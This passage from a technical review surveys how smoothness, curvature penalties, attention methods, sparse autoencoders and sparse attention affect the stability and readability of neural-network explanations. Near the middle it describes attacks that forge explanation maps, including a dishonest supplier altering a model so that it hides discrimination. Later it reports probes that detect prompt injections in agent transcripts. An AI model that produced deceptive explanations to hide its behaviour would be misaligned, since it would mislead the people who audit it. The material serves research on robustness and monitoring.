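In the example, the limit is 6.3 and the actual change is 4. If the second derivative never exceeded 10, the slope could change by at most 0.03 over the same distance.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with many inputs. An attacker who holds the class score constant moves along a surface in the space of images, and the gradient is at right angles to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move turns the gradient a long way. The change in the gradient's direction is at most the surface's greatest curvature multiplied by the length of the path along it. This path can be much longer than the straight line between the original and altered images, so images that look the same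 may have very different maps. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so low curvature guarantees stability, but an attack may fail even where curvature is high.

### Smoothing only the explanation

The simplest remedy is to compute explanations on a copy of the trained classifier that uses softplus activations, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. Lowering $\beta$ makes softplus bend more gently and reduces the theorem's limit proportionally. As Dombrowski and colleagues lowered $\beta$, the forged maps reverted to the original ones. Attacks designed for the smoothed maps were also much less successful than attacks on ordinary maps.

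SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the gradient over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image. For a network with one layer, it is nearly equivalent to using softplus. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) tested SmoothGrad on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The cosine distance between the maps before and after an attack, combined over four attack sizes, was 0.93 for ordinary gradients and 0.49 for SmoothGrad.

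But a smoothed map describes a function that the classifier does not compute. For example, a network can output the larger of two inputs by computing $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). This explanation is unstable, but it is correct at both points because only the larger input affects the output. The softplus copy with $\beta = 1$ has a stable gradient of about (0.5, 0.5) at both points, which wrongly gives the smaller input about as much weight as the larger one.

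In a deep network these differences can build up. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced ReLU with softplus in a trained ResNet-50 that sorted images into ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing, yet its explanations were the most stable in the study. Someone who used such a copy only for explanations would keep the original's predictions, but the explanations would come from a network that can't classify images. Anyone using this remedy should therefore check how often the copy's predictions agree with the original's.

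### Penalising the Hessian during training

If the deployed network is itself smooth, its gradient can be both stable and accurate. Low curvature even makes a gradient explanation more faithful in one respect, because the gradient stays accurate over larger input changes. When an input changes by $d$, predicting the change in output from the slope alone gives an error of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\nu d^2$, where $\nu$ is the greatest curvature. For $d = 0.1$, the error can be as large as 10 when $\nu$ is 2,000 but no more than 0.05 when $\nu$ is 10. However, the experiments on training for smoothness measured stability, not this kind of accuracy.

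In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added the squared Frobenius norm of the input Hessian to the training loss, with weight $\zeta$. They estimated the norm with random vectors, as Hoffman and colleagues did for the Jacobian. They also derived a bound on the Hessian that decreases as the network's weights or the softplus parameter $\beta$ get smaller, so they suggested weight decay and training with softplus activations as further remedies.

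The experiment used a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. Similarity in the table is the correlation between the gradient maps with and without noise. Each row from the third on uses both weight decay and softplus with $\beta = 10$.

| Training | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
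| ReLU, weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Softplus, no Hessian penalty | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| Hessian penalty, $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ | 88.2% | 0.73 |
| Hessian penalty, $\zeta = 10^{-4}$ | 86.5% | 0.88 |
| Hessian penalty, $\zeta = 10^{-2}$ | 82.7% | 0.90 |

The mildest penalty in the table raised similarity by 0.24 and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Strengthening it from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ lowered accuracy by almost four points and hardly improved similarity. Similarity was measured by correlation, which ignores the overall size of the gradient, so smaller gradients alone would not have made the maps more similar.

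However, the test used random noise, which mostly misses the directions an attacker would look for. The bound on the Hessian covers both random and adversarial perturbations in theory, but the experiment shows only that random noise became less disruptive.

### Smooth Surface Regularization

Wang and colleagues did use attacks. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), penalises the largest eigenvalue of an approximate input Hessian of the loss:

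$$H \approx W\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top$$

The columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores, and $p$ is the list of class probabilities. The matrix in the middle is the softmax Jacobian, which also governs the stability of attention. The nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a matrix with one row per class, so for CIFAR-10 they can be computed from a 10-by-10 matrix instead of one with 3,072 rows.

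For two classes, the penalty reduces to $p(1-p)\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert^2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the gradients of the two scores. It is therefore close to a gradient penalty weighted most heavily where the network is uncertain. With the same gradients, it is about 25 times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99. The formula leaves out the kinks of ReLU, which are the only places where the gradient of a raw class score changes, so it does not fully explain why maps of that gradient would become more stable.

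The tests used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The first attack is meant to move the explanation away from the most important pixels, and the second is the 2019 forgery method. The table again reports the combined cosine distance, where lower is better.

| Training | First attack | Forgery attack | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.72 | not reported | not reported |
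| SSR | 0.45 | 0.41 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training | 0.55 | 0.47 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 0.03 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

SSR did slightly better than adversarial training in less time. It is unclear how much SSR reduces accuracy, because the paper reports accuracy only on the training images and gives no figure for the ordinary network. But raising the penalty weight from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered training accuracy from 81% to 62%.

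IG-NORM, an earlier method that directly penalises changes in the explanation, produced by far the most stable maps, but its network got half of the training images wrong. As with the softplus copy, the most stable explanations came from the worst classifier. Wang and colleagues found IG-NORM slow to train and sensitive to its starting weights, so it may be capable of higher accuracy than it reached here.

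### A higher learning rate instead of a penalty

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that ordinary training can have the same effect as a penalty if the learning rate is high enough. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is a parameter and $a$ the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta a$, so training converges only if $a$ is below $2/\eta$. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers this limit from 20 to 4.

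That is curvature with respect to the parameters, but explanations depend on the inputs. The two are connected because a network multiplies its inputs by its first-layer weights. If the output is $f(\theta x)$, its derivative with respect to the weight is $x f'(\theta x)$ and its derivative with respect to the input is $\theta f'(\theta x)$. A network that is insensitive to its weights is therefore insensitive to its inputs, unless the weights are large relative to the inputs. The general proof assumes that a similar ratio, summed over the layers, does not get worse as the learning rate rises. This assumption held for a small network trained on MNIST.

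The main experiments trained ResNet-50 and the image transformer ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette. Sensitivity is the largest change in the gradient's direction that an attack could find, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal).

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
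| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

In ResNet-50, an attack could turn the gradient by about 36 degrees after ordinary training and by about 6 degrees after training with a higher learning rate. The input-gradient penalty did about as well but took roughly four times as long. The paper calls it explicit curvature regularisation, though its formula is the squared-gradient penalty that Drucker and Le Cun introduced.

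The higher learning rate also raised accuracy by six points on both networks, which suggests that the ordinary rate was too low. Mehrpanah and colleagues had chosen it so that all the methods would train. A well-tuned baseline might already have much of the stability that the table shows for the higher rate.

The results were less consistent on other data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a higher learning rate lowered sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, but the gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. The theory also covers only plain stochastic gradient descent and may not hold for adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which most developers use to train language models.

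### Stable explanations that mislead

An explanation that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable under noise and attacks, but it provides no information about the classifier.

Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the layers, may be a less obvious case. In the noise tests on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it had a similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.32 for the plain gradient. But Wang and colleagues left it out of their experiments because a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues suggested that its maps may not depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights and checked whether the explanation changed. A faithful explanation should change a great deal, since the scrambled network no longer makes the same decisions.

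Low curvature doesn't rule out misleading explanations either. Suppose a classifier computes $x_1 + 10x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every real example. Its predictions on real examples depend only on $x_1$, but the gradient is (1, 10), which makes $x_2$ look ten times as important. The function is linear, so its curvature is zero and the gradient explanation is the same for every input.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe earlier attacks that a dishonest supplier could use to alter the model instead of the input. The altered model keeps its outputs on real data but gives almost any explanation the attacker wants. A lender could use such an attack to hide that its credit model discriminates. The three training remedies of 2020 do not address this threat, because they assume that whoever trains the network is honest.

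Other tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. In pixel flipping, researchers replace pixels in order of their supposed importance and measure how quickly the prediction changes. If the explanation is faithful, replacing the top-ranked pixels should have the largest effect. The altered images may differ from anything the network was trained on, so a stricter version retrains the network on them. The experiments above on Hessian penalties, SSR and learning rates measured the stability of explanations and the classifier's accuracy but did not include these tests.

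### Attention maps follow different rules

For transformers, people often use the attention map itself as an explanation, treating the tokens with the largest weights as the most important. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that methods that stabilised gradients often failed to stabilise attention maps and sometimes made them less stable.

They attribute this to the lowest entropy an attention row can reach. If a row over two tokens can have an entropy as low as 0.33, an attack could in principle change its weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. If its entropy must stay above 0.67, the largest possible change is from about 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. High learning rates let the query and key weights grow, which lowers the minimum entropy and allows an attack to change the attention weights more.

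Entropy is only part of the explanation, because this argument limits how far a map could move but does not determine how far a small change in the input will move it. A row with 98% of its weight on one token has low entropy, yet Yudin and colleagues' bound shows that softmax hardly responds to small changes in that row's scores.

The table shows results for an image transformer with softmax attention on Imagenette. Rollout traces attention back through all the layers to the input. Entropy is an average over layers, with a maximum of 5.27.

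| Training | Last layer's map, sensitivity | Average over layers, sensitivity | Rollout, sensitivity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 5.26 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 5.03 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 5.02 |
| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.27 |

The most stable maps were almost completely flat. Their entropy of 5.26 is that of a row with its weight spread evenly over 99% of the patches, so they give almost no indication of which patches matter. The higher learning rate made attention more concentrated and less stable. This may make the network easier to interpret if the concentrated weights fall on the patches it uses, but the study did not test whether they do. Mehrpanah and colleagues similarly note that raising the attention temperature stabilises the maps but makes them diffuse and uninformative.

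The researchers tested their theory by replacing softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. With this change, a higher learning rate did make the attention maps more stable, but only with one of the activation functions they tried. Replacing softmax also means that pretrained weights can't be reused, so the method is little help in explaining an existing language model.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

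The debate over attention in text models began in 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights are a poor guide to why a model makes a prediction. They studied networks that process a text in both directions with a recurrent encoder and then apply one attention layer. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of word importance, according to the summary in Kitada and Iyatomi's *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2021). Jain and Wallace also found very different sets of weights that led to nearly the same prediction. If a classifier makes the same prediction whether its attention is on "horrible" or on "film", neither attention map can be the only explanation.

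Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, and that substituting new weights by hand is not the same as training a model that uses them. However, they found that training the same model from different random starting points could give different attention maps for the same text.

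Such results are less surprising given the architecture, because a recurrent encoder mixes information from neighbouring words into each hidden state before the model applies attention. The hidden state at "film" may already contain the information that the next words are "is horrible", so attention to "film" can carry the same information as attention to "horrible". Transformers also mix information between tokens at every layer, so the attention weight on a token's position may reflect information from other words.

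### SEAT

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, tried to make attention a better explanation by replacing the ordinary weights $w$ with more stable ones, $\tilde{w}$. The name stands for Stable and Explainable Attention. The new weights must meet three conditions:

- The prediction with $\tilde{w}$ is close to the prediction with $w$.
- The words with the largest weights are mostly the same in $\tilde{w}$ and $w$.
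- Adding any small disturbance $\delta$ to $\tilde{w}$ hardly changes the prediction.

Training turns these conditions into a sum of three penalties. Each step searches for the disturbance that changes the prediction most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that change. The overlap between the two sets of top words has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth substitute.

The last condition requires a stable prediction rather than a stable attention map. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal case as one where no disturbance to the attention weights, however large, changes the prediction. But the weights would then explain nothing, because the prediction would be the same whatever they were. Jain and Wallace had used the same kind of insensitivity as evidence against treating attention as an explanation.

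New weights can also do little to meet this condition if the rest of the network stays fixed, as it does in the definition. Suppose a review has two words, whose hidden states contribute 4 and −1 to the score for "negative" before a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. Moving 0.1 of the attention weight from the second word to the first raises the score by 0.5, whatever the starting weights. If those were 0.2 and 0.8, the probability rises from 50% to 62%, but if they were 0.8 and 0.2, it rises only from 95% to 97%. In this example, new weights can reduce the change in probability only by making the classifier more confident, and the first condition limits how far they can do so.

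The second condition assumes that the ordinary weights already pick out the right words. If they don't, SEAT will copy their mistakes. And if the ordinary weights shift to different words when someone swaps in a synonym, $\tilde{w}$ must either shift too or lose its overlap with them.

Despite these problems, Hu and colleagues report good results on four datasets with two kinds of recurrent network and with BERT. SEAT was more stable than the alternatives when they changed the random seed, disturbed the embeddings or replaced words, and it caused almost no loss of accuracy. In one example, they changed "This film is just plain horrible" to "This movie is just plain terrible". The ordinary model went from 99.9% confidence that the review was negative to 59.2% confidence that it was positive. With SEAT, the model still classified the review as negative with 98.9% confidence, and its attention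 map hardly changed. A model trained on disturbed word embeddings did so with 99.9% confidence, but its attention map changed much more.

They also scored SEAT on three measures of interpretability and concluded that it is more faithful than ordinary attention. This goes further than the image studies, which measured only the stability of their explanations. But SEAT is defined so that resemblance to ordinary attention counts as a sign of explainability, an assumption that Jain and Wallace dispute.

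### Training on disturbed attention

Kitada and Iyatomi disturb the attention scores during training and teach the network to give the right answer anyway. The disturbance is

$$r = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores before softmax, and $\epsilon$ sets the size. If word $t$ has attention weight $a_t$ and contributes $v_t$ to the score for the correct class, raising its attention score changes the class score at a rate of $a_t(v_t - \bar{v})$, where $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of all the contributions. The disturbance therefore takes most attention away from words that have a large weight and support the correct answer more than average. A network that relies on one such word will lose accuracy, so training encourages it to make the lead of the important words large enough to survive, or to find support elsewhere in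 the text.

A second version, Attention iAT, builds the disturbance for each word from the differences between its score and the other words' scores. Kitada and Iyatomi designed this to sharpen the contrast between important and unimportant words, which is the opposite of smoothing a row of weights. It makes the network robust to changes in attention without flattening the attention map.

The experiments with Attention iAT used the same kind of recurrent model as Jain and Wallace, on ten datasets for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Compared with ordinary training and with methods that perturb the word embeddings, Attention iAT scored best on nine of the ten, by accuracy or an equivalent measure. Its attention weights also correlated more strongly with gradient-based word importance on all ten. Tests on transformers were left to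 future work.

The higher correlation answers one of Jain and Wallace's objections, but it shows only that two explanations agree. Gradients can also be misleading, as the forged image maps show, and a small change to an embedding may have a very different effect from removing the word. A more direct test would be to delete the words with the largest attention weights and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after deleting the same number of other words.

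## Does smoothing make a language model's mechanisms easier to read?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model with a smoothness penalty and then measures whether its mechanisms become easier to read. Researchers have instead built smoothness over time into the tools they use to read a model. This helps them see what a passage is about, but it does not make individual features easier to explain. The clearest simplification of the model itself has come from sparsity, which removes connections, rather than from smoothing.

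### Features and circuits

A hidden state in Gemma-2-2B, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, is a list of 2,304 numbers, and a single number in it rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of hidden states that correspond to something recognisable, such as text about medicine or the word "In" at the start of a sentence. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state $x$ as a combination of a few features:

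$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and $f$ gives each feature's activity. The function $\sigma$ sets all but the largest activities to zero, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. A typical autoencoder has about 16,000 features, of which about 20 are active at each token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found such features easier to explain than those from comparable methods, and training the autoencoder took orders of magnitude less computation than training the language model.

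A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers run the model on a prompt it completes correctly and on a corrupted version it gets wrong. They then replace activations in the first run with those from the corrupted run, one component at a time, and see which replacements make the answer worse.

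A model could become easier to read in several ways. Its circuits could shrink, so that fewer components account for, for example, 90% of its preference for the right answer. Its features could become clearer, which researchers often test by having a language model describe a feature and checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Interventions could become more predictable, so that strengthening a feature for medical case reports, for instance, makes the model write about patients. This last test matters because the others can mislead. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a feature may help to reconstruct a hidden state without being a unit that the model uses.

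### Splitting hidden states into old and new

An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each token separately, so its training loss treats the features at one token as unrelated to those at the next. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this is a poor assumption for language. In the models they examined, up to 80% of the variance in a hidden state lay within the space spanned by the previous 500 hidden states. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, 500 unrelated vectors would account for only about 22% by chance.

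Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each hidden state into a predictable part and a novel part:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The columns of $D$ are feature directions. An attention layer computes $z_{p,t}$ by combining information from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder as $z_{n,t}$. Only the novel part, $z_{n,t}$, has to be sparse. Calling $z_{p,t}$ "predictable" is a slight overstatement, because the attention layer uses the current hidden state as its query, so the state being predicted helps determine which earlier information is combined.

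Lubana and colleagues fitted the tool to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states for a billion tokens. On web text, it explained 79% of the variance, the same as the best ordinary autoencoder. The predictable part accounted for about 80% of the reconstruction's length but only 17% of the variance, while the novel part accounted for 66% of the variance. This makes sense if the predictable part is large but changes slowly, since variance measures only departures from the average.

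They also separated the slow and fast changes in the hidden states and compared each with the features. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow changes and 0.18 with the fast ones, while the novel part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.35 and 0.54, so they mostly describe what is new at each token.

In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. Ordinary autoencoders showed little of this structure. But tokens in the same event are closer together, so any slowly changing representation would show this pattern to some extent. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart.

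A similar problem affects their test on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The predictable part related the words much as it did in a plain version, "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that it captures the correct grammar. But a description that blended neighbouring words would also treat the two sentences alike. The model also computes its hidden state at "man" before it processes "the boat", the words that show "man" is a verb.

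The intervention test is more informative. The model read a long random walk on a small graph of words, similar to the word grid that Hosseini and colleagues used to study straightening. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another word and checked whether the model's predictions moved to the new word's neighbours. They did for four of the nine words when the replacement used the predictable part, and for none when it used the novel part or ordinary autoencoders. The success rate is modest, but it is some evidence that the model uses what the predictable part describes.

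The tool can be hard to train. In Llama models, the novel part often dominated and the predictable part went unused. Changing how the novel part selects its features fixed this. The predictable part then came to dominate in Llama's middle layers, but not in a late layer about 81% of the way up. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context no longer needed for the next prediction. If so, ordinary autoencoders may suit those layers better.

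### Temporal sparse autoencoders

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary autoencoder but changes its loss. It reserves 20% of the features for high-level content, such as the topic, and the new loss encourages only these features to stay similar from one token to the next.

A plain penalty on changes would be lowest if the high-level features never changed at all. The loss avoids this by comparing different texts. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level features at a token in text $i$ and those at the preceding token in text $j$. For text $i$, the extra loss is

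$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

with a matching term for the reverse comparison. With two texts, suppose the similarity is 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts. The loss is then 0.37. If the features were constant, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69. Features therefore have to be steady within a text and different between texts.

The method made high-level features steadier. Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of exam questions. Classifiers using temporal features identified the subject and the particular question considerably better than those using ordinary features, and they identified parts of speech as well or nearly as well. Reconstruction was nearly as good as with ordinary autoencoders.

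However, the individual features were no easier to explain. In Gemma-2-2B, automatic explanations scored 0.83 on average for the temporal autoencoder and for both ordinary types. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the temporal autoencoder scored 0.81, while the other two scored 0.83 and 0.85.

The temporal features worked better for steering. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened 30 features in Gemma-2-2B and used another language model to judge whether the output contained the intended concept and still made sense. The temporal features gave a better trade-off between the two. At a very high strength, the feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case history, while its counterpart in an ordinary autoencoder produced a string of repeated digits. This is probably because steering keeps a feature active over a whole passage, which is normal for a feature about the topic but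 not for one that responds to a single word.

Bhalla and colleagues also replaced the comparison between texts with the simplest smoothness penalty, the squared difference between the high-level features of neighbouring tokens. In Pythia-160M, this lowered accuracy by 0.07 for the subject and 0.10 for the question, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also left the features rougher than those of an ordinary autoencoder. The temporal autoencoder's benefit therefore seems to come from making features distinguish one text from another, which a penalty on change alone does not do.

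### Learning how long each feature lasts

Both methods decide in advance which part of the description should be slow. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide. Each feature $j$ has a state $h_j$ that carries over from token to token:

$$h_j^{(t)} = r_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - r_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activity at the current token and $r_j$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its old state that it keeps. Features are not penalised for changing quickly, so a feature learns a high $r_j$ only if keeping its old state helps to reconstruct later hidden states. Most features turned out to be fast, and a small number were slow.

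The slow features were the hardest to explain. In Gemma-2-2B, automatic explanations scored 0.79 for the slowest 1% of features and 0.89 for the fastest half. In Pythia-160M, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93. Fast features are easy to describe because they respond to things like the phrase "all of", while slow features respond to scattered words within a broad subject. The test may be unfair to slow features because it requires a description of the particular tokens at which a feature fires. As a group, the slow features identified the current subject almost as well as features that the researchers had picked using the subject labels.

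Luo and colleagues also compared their method with the other two:

| Tool, on Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained | Variance explained by the 20 largest entries per token | Entries in use per token | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 73% | 72% | 20 | 0.87 |
| Temporal sparse autoencoder | 70% | 68% | 20 | 0.85 |
| Persistent sparse autoencoder | 73% | 69% | 560 | 0.85 |
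| Temporal feature analysis | 62% | 29% | 3,678 | not tested |

The last row shows that the predictable part describes each hidden state with thousands of entries, more than the hidden state itself contains. A researcher therefore can't read it as a short list of concepts, but can plot it to see where one event ends and another begins. Its variance score is lower than the one Lubana and colleagues reported, which may be partly because a rival group tuned it.

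Slow features may be useful for monitoring. Luo and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B read transcripts of an AI agent, some containing prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page). They trained a classifier to detect the injection at the point where it ended, then tested it on later tokens. Fast features and ordinary autoencoders detected the injection best at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance on later tokens. The slow features kept a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later. Pushing Gemma's hidden state along the direction the slow features indicated also had the largest effect on whether it reported an injection.

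The signal probably lasts so long because the language model itself carries the information and reactivates the features, not just because the features retain their earlier state. One slow feature that Luo and colleagues list, for cosmology, keeps 92% of its state at each token, so it loses about half after eight tokens and almost all after 350.

All three tools show that the language model already contains slowly changing information that ordinary autoencoders describe poorly. Because they leave the model unchanged, they do not show whether training it to be smoother would make it easier to read.

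### Removing attention connections

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) changes the model to make its attention sparse. An attention head normally gives every visible token some weight, however small, so a researcher tracing where information came from has to consider every connection. Penalising the size of the weights does not help, because each row sums to 1 however the weights are distributed. The method therefore adds a gate to every connection. The gate is open with probability $\text{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j)$, and a closed gate sets that attention weight to exactly zero.

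Training an existing model further then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that

$$L_{\text{task}} \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a ceiling slightly above the original model's loss. The strength of the penalty adjusts itself. When the loss is below the ceiling, training puts more weight on closing gates, and when the loss is above it, more weight on prediction. This avoids having to guess a suitable $\lambda$.

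| Model | Parameters | Loss before | Loss after | Attention connections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

These increases in loss raise perplexity by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. The texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. In a 64-token text, an average head in the sparse GPT-2 uses fewer than ten connections in total.

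Draye and colleagues found that the sparse models had much smaller circuits. On tasks such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to, 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections were enough to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, the circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9, and the remaining heads showed a cleaner induction pattern.

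The number of heads in a circuit is better evidence than the number of connections, because the penalty does not directly limit how many heads take part in a task. It does close more than 99% of all connections, so a circuit measured in connections is almost certain to shrink.

Sparse attention also made it easier to connect features with circuits. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced how features for "large" raised the score of "small". Five heads accounted for 80% of the effect in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the ordinary GPT-2. All five read from the position of "large" and wrote to the end of the prompt. Over ten such analyses, computing the influence of each attention component took minutes instead of hours.

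A smaller circuit in the sparse model is not necessarily a simplified version of the original model's circuit. The two models make similar predictions, partly because training encouraged the sparse model's predictions to match the original's, but they could reach those predictions differently. Someone who wants to understand a deployed model would therefore have to deploy the sparse version or show that both models work in the same way. Draye and colleagues also leave open how the method would perform on larger models and on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

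A stricter approach is to make the weights themselves sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained models in which almost all the weights are zero, so each unit receives input from only a few others. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this produces compact circuits, and disabling parts of the network confirmed that the circuits were both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour being studied. More sparsity makes the circuits easier to read but the model less capable, although a larger model improves the trade-off. Training takes substantially more computation than usual, and it is hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually,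 far more than in ordinary models.

### Anthropic's replacement layers

*Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, describes an attempt to simplify attention without changing the model. The team trained a separate attention layer with many heads to imitate one layer of an existing model, hoping that each new head would do one recognisable job. To encourage this, they pushed each head's matrices towards low rank, so the matrices act along only a few directions. In some versions they also made the attention maps sparse.

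The penalty they favoured in theory has the form

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

for each head. $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends and $W_{OV}$ determines what it passes on. The nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it grows with the number of directions the matrix uses.

Two examples show why $\beta$ has to lie between 1/2 and 1. Suppose two unrelated jobs each need a norm of 1 in both matrices. One head that does both has norms of 2 and 2 and a penalty of $4^\beta$, whereas two separate heads have a total penalty of 2, which is smaller if $\beta$ is above 1/2. Suppose instead that an induction head needs a norm of 1 to find the right token but 10 to copy everything about it. Splitting it into ten heads gives a total penalty of 10, whereas keeping it as one head gives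 a penalty of $10^\beta$, which is smaller if $\beta$ is below 1.

The replacement layers contained some interpretable heads, including some that seemed to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the team could not resolve its training difficulties. Jermyn and colleagues think the approach could probably work, though not easily, and ask readers to treat the update like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

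A related experiment suggests that heads are not always the right unit for a circuit. The team trained a tool to describe what an attention layer in an 18-layer model does as a set of features, each of which could use any mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the tool needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. Even in a small circuit, like the sparse GPT-2's nine-head copying circuit, each head may therefore do several jobs.

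### Why smoothing could make circuits larger

Smoothing attention across neighbouring tokens can have the opposite effect to sparsity. If a head puts all its weight on one token, a blur that spreads this weight over three neighbours leaves three connections to trace instead of one. If every token draws on three others at each of 12 layers, there are $3^{12}$, or about 530,000, possible paths from the output back to the input, compared with a single path when there is one connection per layer.

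Smoothness and readability can be compatible when the relevant information covers a whole phrase, because fusedmax tends to give adjacent words equal attention weights, and a person can read each such block as a single item.

There is a stronger argument that low input curvature helps. Swapping activations one at a time is slow in a large model, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effect of each swap. These estimates assume that the network is roughly linear between the original activation and its replacement. They should therefore be more accurate in a network with less curvature, just as gradient explanations stay accurate over larger changes. This would make circuits easier to find but not smaller, and the argument still needs to be tested on a language model.

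Another option is to train for readability directly. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden states through a layer of labelled concepts before predicting a token. They report that this reduces performance slightly, by an amount that does not grow with scale, and that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In larger models, the concepts matched human labels more closely. The method uses labels for over 33,000 concepts and does not assume that the concepts change smoothly.

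### The nearest thing to a direct test

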